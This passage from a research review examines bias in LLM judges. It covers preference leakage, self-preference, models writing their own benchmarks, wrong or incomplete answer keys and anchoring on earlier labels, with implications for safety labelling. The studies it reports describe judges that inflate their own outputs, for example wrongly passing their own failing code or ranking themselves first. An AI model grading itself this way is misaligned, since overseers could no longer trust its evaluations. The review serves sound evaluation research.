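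The 5.2% result is especially relevant to labelling because it comes from direct preference optimisation, in which the related model picked the better of two answers instead of writing one for the student to imitate. Training on these choices passed on much less of what the judge rewarded than training on the model's full answers did.

Mixing in other data also reduced the bias. The researchers kept 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the generator's answers and filled the rest of the 30,000 with answers written by humans or by various other models. The score rose with the generator's share, and they found no threshold below which leakage disappeared.

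The two versions reach opposite conclusions about the effect of student size. The first reported more bias towards larger students, but it compared only Mistral 7B with Qwen2.5 14B, which differ in much more than size. The ICLR version compares several sizes within each family and generally finds more bias towards smaller students. For Llama 3 students, the average score falls from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion. The trend is less regular for Qwen2.5, whose 3-billion-parameter student has the highest score, 35.4%.

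### What passes from generator to student

The judges were right between 41% and 53% of the time when asked whether one of their own students had written an answer, which is about as good as guessing. A small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers carried traces of the generator.

Some of those traces are stylistic. When another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format reduced it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes reduced it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. A rewriting model adds its own style, so these figures don't fully separate style from content.

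Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions (7.7%), where an answer is usually right or wrong, and highest on programming (31.4%). In a separate test on comparisons that people had labelled, telling the judge to be impartial didn't reduce its bias towards related models. Adjusting its verdicts using held-out examples cut the bias by more than half.

### Training the judge on one source, several or people

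Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, changed the judge's training data instead of the student's. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers to a general set of questions. The answers came from Llama models alone, from Llama and three other model families, or from people. The tuned models then compared summaries of 100 news articles, and the researchers measured how much the models preferred Llama's summaries to those from other sources, with zero meaning no preference.

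| Source of the judge's fine-tuning data | 8B judge | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.238 |
| Llama only | 0.193 | 0.122 to 0.179 |
| Several model families | 0.159 | 0.115 to 0.126 |
| People | −0.013 | 0.060 |

The ranges cover answers from smaller and larger generators. Every kind of fine-tuning reduced the preference for Llama's summaries, including fine-tuning on Llama's own answers, and human data reduced it most. Data from several model families had a small advantage over data from one, between 0.007 and 0.053.

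The smaller judge's result was near zero because, after training on human answers, it chose the summaries from every source almost exactly half the time. It may have become fair, or it may have lost the ability to tell good summaries from bad ones. Comparing its choices with human rankings could help show which happened.

Judges can also learn a preference from the labels they train on. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), judge models fine-tuned on GPT-4's verdicts chose GPT-4's answers over an unrelated model's much more often than their quality justified. The proposed cause is that GPT-4's verdicts already favoured its own answers, and the new judges learned that pattern.

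### Models that write their own tests

A related model can also distort an evaluation by writing the test. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models generate benchmarks and then take them. The researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a reference group and compared this ratio with the same ratio on a human-made benchmark. The ratio was higher on tests the models had written themselves, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. The mathematics gain equals about 10% of the average model's accuracy.

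To find the cause, they tested the effects of the questions and the answer key separately. When a model answered human-written questions and its own answers served as the key, its ratio in mathematics rose by 0.092. Having the model write the questions, with another model labelling them in place of humans, raised the ratio by only 0.025, and having it paraphrase human questions raised it by 0.021. Wrong labels therefore accounted for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. As in the agreement formula, the ratio rises because a model scores points for repeating the key's mistakes.

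Yuan and colleagues then had the generators share topics, paraphrase each other's questions and revise their labels after seeing the others' answers. In mathematics, these steps reduced the bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the generators' benchmarks reduced it to 0.022, because no single model's tendencies dominated the test. But pooling doesn't correct wrong labels, and even after the revisions, the model that checked the labels still judged about 11% of them wrong.

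A model can have an advantage on a test it wrote, and the advantage can grow when it also grades the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, for translation into English. When an independent metric scored the translations, the models ranked 0.09 to 0.24 of a place higher on their own tests than on their rivals'. When each model also graded the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 of a place, and each ranked itself first.

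The texts partly explain the advantage. In those languages, the models produced narrow and often repetitive writing, which each model could translate better when the writing was its own. The advantage was much smaller for translations out of English. It also nearly disappeared for Gemini and Claude on chat prompts in English and Korean, though GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 of a place too high.

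Other researchers found no such advantage. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), models from four families wrote tests of finding anomalies in text, and no family did best on its own test. For *DevBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 candidate tasks. Belonging to the same family as a task's writer had no significant effect on whether a model passed, and models ranked in much the same order on all three sets of tasks (correlations of at least 0.91). The *DevBench* tasks went through validation and human review, which may have removed many of the errors that a related model could exploit.

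### From general chat to safety labels

The main preference leakage experiments used general chat, so applying their results to safety labels is an inference. There still seems to be no direct replication on safety data. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (Nahhas, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studies a similarly subjective label, how well a children's story reflects a culture's customs. It uses one judge's scores for training and a judge from another family for testing, a design meant to prevent leakage rather than measure it.

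The inference is fairly direct for a chat assistant when a relative of the model that generated its training data grades its replies to harmful requests, because those replies can carry the generating model's style. It is less direct for a guard model, whose one-word verdict has no style to reward. For guard models, the closer comparison is the wrong-label effect that Yuan and colleagues measured. However, they tested models on answer keys the models had written themselves, while a guard is usually only a relative or student of the model that labelled the data.

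Safety researchers do use related models in ways that could allow leakage. Schaffelder and Gatt also tested their tuned models on harmful requests, with Llama 3.1 70B grading how harmful the replies were. The judge had written the training answers for some of these models and was the base model for others. Its relationship to the models therefore varied with the training data being studied, which could explain some of the differences in harmfulness scores. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that the judge's biases could have affected the size of their results and that a human check would help.

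*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checks its judge against human annotators. GPT-4o mini helped build the cleaned training data and then graded the trained models. The annotators reviewed 100 replies that it had called safe and 100 that it had called unsafe, and agreed with it on 93%. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-4o mini had called the reply safe and the annotators considered it unsafe. The researchers conclude that their reported rates of harm are slightly too low.

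The underestimate could be larger than that when harmful replies are rare. In the sample, 13% of the replies the judge called safe were unsafe, and 99% of those it called unsafe were. If the judge flags 10% of a model's replies and these proportions hold, the true rate of harm is 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13, or about 22%. The check also pools models trained on the cleaned data with models that weren't. If the judge misses more harm in the trained models, its scores will overstate the benefit of the training, and the overall agreement of 93% wouldn't show this.

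## Experiments on whether judges favour their own and similar models' answers

A judge often grades answers that it or another model in its family wrote. When it ranks those answers first, it may be biased, or the answers may be the best. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that judges favoured their own news summaries, and that the better a judge was at recognising its own writing, the stronger this preference was. Their study couldn't fully separate bias from quality. Later researchers have tried to isolate self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

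### Separating bias from quality

One way to test whether judges favour their own answers because they are better is to use questions with checkable answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven judges compare their own answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming with those of seven other models. Much of the judges' preference for their own answers was deserved. When exactly one of two mathematics answers was right and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give one, they were generally more likely to prefer it to the right answer.

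Open-ended tasks have no such check. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead take the score that the judge gives its own answer and subtract a "gold" score, which stands in for the answer's true quality. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the gold scores reflect that quality.

Experiments can also hold the answer fixed and change the judge. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight families compare answers from those families, but no judge saw its own output. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 62.0% of the votes in their comparisons and other families' answers an average of 46.0%, so it looks strongly biased. The Yi judge gave its own family 49.7% and the others 50.1%, so it looks fair.

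Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family's answers by 7.6 percentage points, measured in each case against the other three judges. Those judges gave Qwen's answers 54.4% of the votes and Yi's 42.1%. All four judges favoured their own family, by amounts ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma.

### False passes on a checklist

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that grade with a checklist, passing or failing an output on one criterion at a time. Twelve judges graded their own outputs and each other's. On two of the benchmarks, software determines the correct verdict. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems with unit tests.

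For a judge *J* and a model *G*, let *F*(*J*, *G*) be the false-pass rate, the share of criteria that *J* passes among those that *G*'s outputs really fail. The measure of self-preference compares the judge's rate on its own outputs with its average rate on those of unrelated models:

$$\text{ratio}(J) = \frac{F(J,J)}{\text{mean of } F(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}$$

A judge that is equally lenient to everyone has a ratio of 1. The table gives the ratios for seven of the twelve judges.

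| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 |

As a judge, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 (38%) of the 337 LiveCodeBench tests that its own programs failed. Its average false-pass rate for unrelated models was 1.9%, which gives the ratio of 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrongly passed 38% of its own failures, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it wrongly passed 22% of other models' failures. GPT-5's ratio is therefore high both because it was lenient towards its own code and because it rarely passed unrelated models' failures. It was also lenient towards the related model GPT-oss-120B, for which its ratio was 11.9.

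Eight of the twelve judges had LiveCodeBench ratios clearly above 1. On IFEval, eleven had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 on IFEval is based on 7 false passes among 32 failures, too few to show a bias.

HealthBench tests medical advice against criteria that people wrote, many of them matters of judgment. To measure how self-preference changes scores on it, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with reference scores and adjusted for the judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points too many out of 100, and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 too many. Four of the twelve models had reference scores between 57.1 and 60.5, so a bonus as large as GPT-5's could reorder them.

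Other judges showed no bias or scored themselves too low. Llama 4 Maverick was less likely to pass its own failed answers than those of unrelated models, and its adjusted score for itself was almost exactly right. GPT-oss-120B underrated itself by about 1 point.

These HealthBench results are themselves partly circular, because the reference was a majority vote of five judges, one from each family, including GPT-oss-120B. When the researchers removed GPT-oss-120B's vote, its ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26, and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. Self-preference was also higher on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, which suggests it may matter for safety grading, where many verdicts depend on similar judgments.

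### One answer ranked by eight judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series. All eight answered the same 620 questions from practising US physicians, then each ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote which. The study covers 13,760 judgments, including those from further tests on simulated consultations and different instructions.

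Its main measure is the average position that the other seven judges gave an answer minus the position given by the model that wrote it. Every judge ranks the same answer, so its quality can't explain a difference. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. The positions in the table below are calculated from the share of competing answers that each judge ranked below its own.

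| Judge | Average place from the other seven | Average place from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

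Claude Opus 5 looks only moderately biased, but the other judges already placed its answers second on average, so it had little room to rank them higher. The other judges also contribute to every difference, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the other seven down. This effect accounts for an eighth of the average difference. Compared with an unbiased ranking, judges would have raised their own answers by about 1.07 places.

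Scores and ranks can give different impressions of whether a judge favours its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. A study that compared only raw scores would have concluded that Terra underrated its own answers.

Removing the scoring criteria left the average almost unchanged, at 1.26 places. The bias was smaller in the simulated consultations, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on their length.

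Ansari and colleagues also report that judges placed their own family's two answers an average of 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. This average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so the researchers say it can't separate a preference for related models' answers from a preference for the judge's own.

The two averages together do allow an estimate. Let *x* be how much higher a judge places its own answer than the six unrelated judges do, and *y* how much higher it places its relative's answer. The seven other judges in the main measure include one relative, so the measure equals *x* − *y*/7. If the family measure gives both judges equal weight, it equals (*x* + *y*)/2. Then

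$$x - \frac{y}{7} = 1.22 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{x+y}{2} = 1.27$$

give *x* ≈ 1.39 and *y* ≈ 1.16. Judges favoured their relative's answers almost as much as their own, so replacing a model with its sibling as the judge would remove only about a sixth of the bias. In the preference leakage experiments, by contrast, using another member of the generator's series as the judge cut the score by more than half. There the judges graded students of their relatives rather than the relatives themselves.

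### The evaluator-quality objection

A judge may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is correct. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this accounts for most of the self-preference in earlier studies. A model that can't solve a problem is often also poor at grading solutions to it, so a test restricted to a judge's own wrong answers selects the questions the judge is least competent to grade. Even an unbiased judge would pick its own answer half the time if it guessed on all of them.

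Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The competing right answer stays the same. The judge votes again, and the researchers subtract the two probabilities:

$$\text{excess} = P(\text{votes for own wrong answer}) - P(\text{votes for another model's wrong answer})$$

Only the excess counts as self-preference. For open-ended tasks, an answer is "wrong" if a panel of other models preferred the competing answer. The researchers applied the control to four earlier studies, including those by Chen, Wei and colleagues and by Panickssery and colleagues, using 16 models and nine datasets. The table shows some of the results.

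| Judge and task | Vote for own wrong answer | Vote for another's wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, mathematics | 48.1% | 49.6% | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

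About half of the original findings lost statistical significance. In the rerun of the news summary study, GPT-4 voted for another model's inferior summary more often than for its own inferior one, which is the opposite of self-preference.

The control is imperfect because two answers can lose to the same competitor and still differ in quality. The summaries that replaced GPT-4's came from newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better even when they lost. On average, though, the win rates of judges and their replacements matched well, with a correlation of 0.85. Results were consistent when the replacements were limited to models of similar ability.

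The abstract and body of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describe its main figure, 89.6%, in conflicting ways. According to the abstract, the findings that survive the control cover "89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which would mean that most of the bias is real. The body attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to evaluator uncertainty and concludes that only 10.4% exceeds the control. The conference's lay summary gives a third version, in which true self-preference is absent from 89.6% of reported instances.

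The study's results show that the body of the paper is right and that 89.6% is the average share of the measured bias that the control removed. The average covers the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside the news summaries. It includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge favours the other model's wrong answer. Counting each of those as 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

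Even the 85% figure can mislead, because the original measure captured more than bias. A judge that guesses at random would score 50% on it, and the control correctly removes all of that. The excess in percentage points is more informative. It is near or below zero for many small judges, but between 10 and 20 points for Qwen2.5 72B on all three checkable tasks. The objection shows that earlier studies greatly overstated self-preference and often attributed it to the wrong models, but it doesn't show that large judges are impartial.

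The control also weakens the evidence for a proposed remedy, having judges reason at length before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that this made judges favour their own mistakes less. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit. For Qwen2.5 7B in mathematics, the excess was 18.9 points with reasoning and 9.4 without. Pombal and colleagues also found that more reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more accurate on IFEval but raised its ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6.

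### Whether the objection reaches the newer results

The checklist ratio already provides much of the control, since it divides a judge's false-pass rate on its own failures by its false-pass rate on other models' failures. A judge that guessed on everything would have a ratio of 1. The objection can still apply if a strong model's failures are subtler than weaker models' failures, and so harder for any judge to catch.

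Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only the tests that both had failed. GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as Claude Sonnet's, and 12 times as likely as Qwen3 235B's. These estimates rest on 209 and 247 tests and are imprecise, but the lowest plausible value for either is about 3. On HealthBench, the same restriction left ratios of 1.46 and 1.44. The restriction considerably reduces GPT-5's ratio of 20 but does not eliminate the difference. Some of the remaining difference may still come from difficulty, because two programs can fail the same test for reasons that are not equally obvious.

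If a poor judge in the ranking study ordered the eight answers at random, it would put its own in place 4.5 on average. This could explain all of the apparent bias of the two Qwen models, because the other judges placed their answers near the bottom. But the other judges already placed the answers of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash better than 4.5 on average. Random ranking would have lowered these answers, yet all three models ranked their own higher than the other judges did. Random ranking also can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average place of 1.7 when the other judges gave them 4.7.

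The ranking study has no outside standard for the true order of the answers, because Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review. Any one judge might be right about its own answers, but all eight can't be, because their rankings contradict each other.

Awuni and colleagues had human labels for part of their data. They estimated how much more likely an answer was to win when it came from the judge's own model family, then added the human verdict to their statistical model as a measure of quality. The estimated effect barely changed (0.370 before and 0.382 after, in log-odds). The two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled, so this check could have missed small differences in quality.

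### Similar models from different families

Choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee independence. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similarly models behave, whoever developed them. Its score works like Cohen's kappa, but calculates observed agreement from the probabilities that two models assign to each option of multiple-choice questions. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. For example, if two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions, they would by chance both be right on 49% and give the same wrong answer on 0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 3%, so chance agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, the score is (0.76 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. Unlike the error correlation φ, this score counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

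Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions as right or wrong, without seeing an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, because capable judges resemble other capable models, whose answers are more often right. Controlling for each model's accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they remained significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

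These correlations can arise without judges favouring any particular model. A judge without an answer key will pass a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake itself, so shared mistakes raise the marks it gives, as the agreement formula predicts.

### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed three main causes of self-preference: the judge recognises its own work, favours familiar text, or shares the answer's errors.

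Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour their own answers because they recognise them. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each output. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for programs that judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. But judges may be more likely to label a program as their own if they already rate it as correct, in which case leniency would explain the recognition. In the preference leakage experiments, judges favoured their own students' answers even though they couldn't tell which answers were their students'.

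Telling a judge who wrote an answer had opposite effects in two studies. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used the labels "your own selection" and "another language model" instead. Ten models each picked 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200, then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Selections with the "own" label scored about 0.4 points higher, whether or not the label was true. The results may differ because a judge responds to the words "your own" but doesn't connect a product name with itself. Telling a judge that it wrote something can therefore bias it, but most of the bias in the ranking study appeared without any label.

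Familiarity has stronger support. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, so text close to what the model would write has low perplexity. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned roughly twice the probability per token (a word or part of one) to answers from their own family as to other answers. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, but this is a statistical association, and familiarity may not have caused that share of the effect. Pombal and colleagues found less support, since the LiveCodeBench ratio was still 1.48 among the outputs with the lowest perplexity under the judges.

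The story experiment is also consistent with familiarity. The models chose from a list of ideas that were already written, so their own style could not appear in the selections. When the selections were unlabelled, self-preference disappeared, after adjusting for quality and strictness, in the eight judges that distinguished adequately between selections. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so a recognisable pattern of choices was not enough to produce the bias.

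Shared errors fit the programming results best. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it may write a program for the wrong task and then approve the program because it misreads the problem again. But shared errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. If they were, the excess should have disappeared in another version of the control, where Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Instead, the results were consistent with the main ones.

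Guard models give one-word verdicts, which have no style for a judge to favour, so the main concern is that the judge and the guard model make the same errors. Switching to a judge from another model family does little to help if the new judge misreads the same items.

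## Experiments on wrong, missing and self-written answer keys

Giving a judge an answer key limits how much its own preferences can affect the verdict. But the key may be wrong or incomplete, and the judge may not follow it. Several research groups have studied these problems by changing the key on purpose and measuring how the verdicts change.

### Keys that the judge writes

The easiest answer key to produce is one that the judge writes itself. Kim and colleagues tried this with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, using the most accurate model from each provider in turn as the judge. The resulting scores overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those related to the judge, because models often share wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice.

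Suppose the judge gets a share *b* of all questions wrong, and the model under test also gets a share *f* of those questions wrong. If it then picks the judge's wrong option a share *s* of the time, it gains undeserved credit on those questions, but it loses credit wherever it was right and the judge was wrong:

$$\text{score} - \text{accuracy} = b\,[\,sf - (1-f)\,]$$

At *s* = 0.6, the model gains overall only if it fails more than 62.5% of the questions that the judge fails. For example, if the judge is wrong on 15% of questions and a weak model fails 80% of those, the model's score is 4.2 points too high. For a close relative, *s* can be near 1. Two Llama models in the study chose the same option on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. At that rate, the same weak model would score 8.6 points too high.

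A different provider doesn't guarantee a lower *s*. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though the two models have no publicly known connection. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of model and judge against true labels.

A judge can also consult its own answer while it grades. In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven judges marked answers from three other models as correct or incorrect. These included 4,200 answers to questions from MMLU Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. In one condition, the judge solved the question before giving its verdict. In the other, it also received its own earlier answer, presented as the reference.

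Without the reference, the judges passed too many answers. On MMLU Pro, the share they passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Whether a judge had answered a question correctly correlated only weakly with whether it graded that question correctly (0.13 to 0.29, after adjusting for whether the graded answer was right). With the reference, the correlations rose to between 0.41 and 0.59.

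Lin and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a developer can then choose a judge by its test scores. It also means the judge more often misgrades answers to questions it got wrong itself. On MMLU Pro, the self-written reference improved grading only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions. Lin and colleagues warn that a judge might reject a correct answer because it differs from the judge's own wrong one, although they didn't count how often this happened. The same reference would presumably favour a student that had learned the judge's wrong answers.

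### Keys that contradict what the judge knows

Judges sometimes ignore an answer key that someone else supplies. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four collections and replaced the correct reference answers with wrong ones. Thirteen judges then graded answers that matched either the original reference or its replacement. They were supposed to grade by the reference they received, whether or not it was correct.

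Some replacements were random answers of the same type. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, for example, the key named Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. GPT-5 wrote the others, which were plausible errors. For a question about what Iceland is made of, it replaced "volcanoes" with "glaciers". The researchers kept only the plausible errors that all thirteen judges had recognised as wrong.

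The table shows how far each judge's accuracy fell, in percentage points, when a wrong key replaced the original. Accuracy here means how often the judge graded according to the key it was given. SciQ contains science questions and NQ-Open contains general-knowledge questions.

| Judge | SciQ, random error | SciQ, plausible error | NQ-Open, random error | NQ-Open, plausible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
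| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 33.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.6 | 15.7 | 24.2 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 37.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Judges departed from the key by rejecting answers that matched it or accepting answers that contradicted it. When the SciQ key was a random wrong answer, GPT-4o accepted only 14% of the answers that matched it, and Qwen2.5 72B accepted the true answer 77% of the time.

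These judges were right about the facts, and a judge that overrules a bad key could in principle expose the key's mistakes. But mistakes in a real key are more likely to resemble the plausible errors, and judges mostly graded by those. On NQ-Open, Llama 3.3 70B graded in line with plausible wrong keys 93% of the time, and GPT-5 98%. GPT-5 had identified every one of these keys as wrong when the researchers asked about them separately. It had no way to report this in the grading task, because its verdict covered only the answer.

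Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the key reduced its drop on SciQ with random errors from 48.7 points to 34.1, while asking it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one, and in all of them GPT-4o had overridden the key with its own knowledge. With plausible errors, reasoning reduced the drop from 22.0 points to 17.8.

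### Earlier scores and labels in view

A judge may also see another model's verdict on the item it is grading, as often happens when systems revise and regrade an answer several times. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on eight judges, which scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. In another, it also read that the text was a revision, which attempt it was and its earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier scores at random from 0 to just under the pass mark of 4, so they carried no information about quality.

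Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this information. The average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

The size of the earlier score didn't always matter. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's scores fell from 5 to just over 4, by almost the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The judge may have been responding to being told that the text had failed before, or to the attempt number, which appeared alongside the score. But for one summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the experiment didn't test whether a high score would make a judge more lenient.

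A second experiment is closer to safety labelling. It used 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns, which people had sorted into three categories, from compliant to prohibited. A classifier based on Llama 3 8B had labelled 222 of them wrongly. GPT-4.1 relabelled these items with and without the classifier's label in view.

| GPT-4.1's label on the 222 errors | Classifier's label hidden | Classifier's label visible |
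|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 48 | 25 |
| Same wrong label as the classifier | 146 | 181 |
| Other outcomes | 28 | 16 |

Seeing the wrong label roughly halved the number of corrections. But even with the labels hidden, GPT-4.1 repeated two thirds of the classifier's errors, although the two models come from different companies. Over all 441 items, GPT-4.1 was right 49% of the time and agreed with the classifier 71% of the time when it couldn't see the labels. Using the classifier's labels as the answer key would therefore have overstated its accuracy by 22 percentage points. Both models may have misunderstood what the system's operators meant by their categories.

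For the 219 items that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a randomly chosen wrong label. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 items it had got right without a label, it changed 17 to the wrong label. AgentDoG's consistency check also gives the checking model the assigned label, so the check may let some wrong labels through for the same reason.

The researchers also told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores and other metadata. With this warning, its accuracy on these 219 items was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. The warning helped less on the classifier's errors, where the visible label still reduced the correction rate from 29.7% to 22.5%. It didn't help in a scoring test on one summary, where the score fell by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Reasoning before the verdict increased the fall to 0.63 points.

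### Records with missing entries

A reference can also mislead a judge without containing a false statement. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to check whether answers cited a technical standard that was still in force. They used 48 cases from the published index of RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. In each case, a newer document had replaced the one the answer cited. The judges always saw both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, but the researchers had removed sentences from the abstracts that said one document replaced the other.

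When the judges also received a correct record of replacements, they caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations. A lookup in the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Record reads "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | Record headed as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
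|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse on these cases with the incomplete record than with no record. The results were similar when the researchers deleted a different random half, although the two halves overlapped. With the literally true wording "no replacement recorded", the judges regained few of the catches they had lost.

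Most of the misses contained no comment. The researchers then added a way for judges to report that the record conflicted with the documents. Gemini used it in 14 of the 24 cases, so it had often detected the problem. The other judges each used it at most three times.

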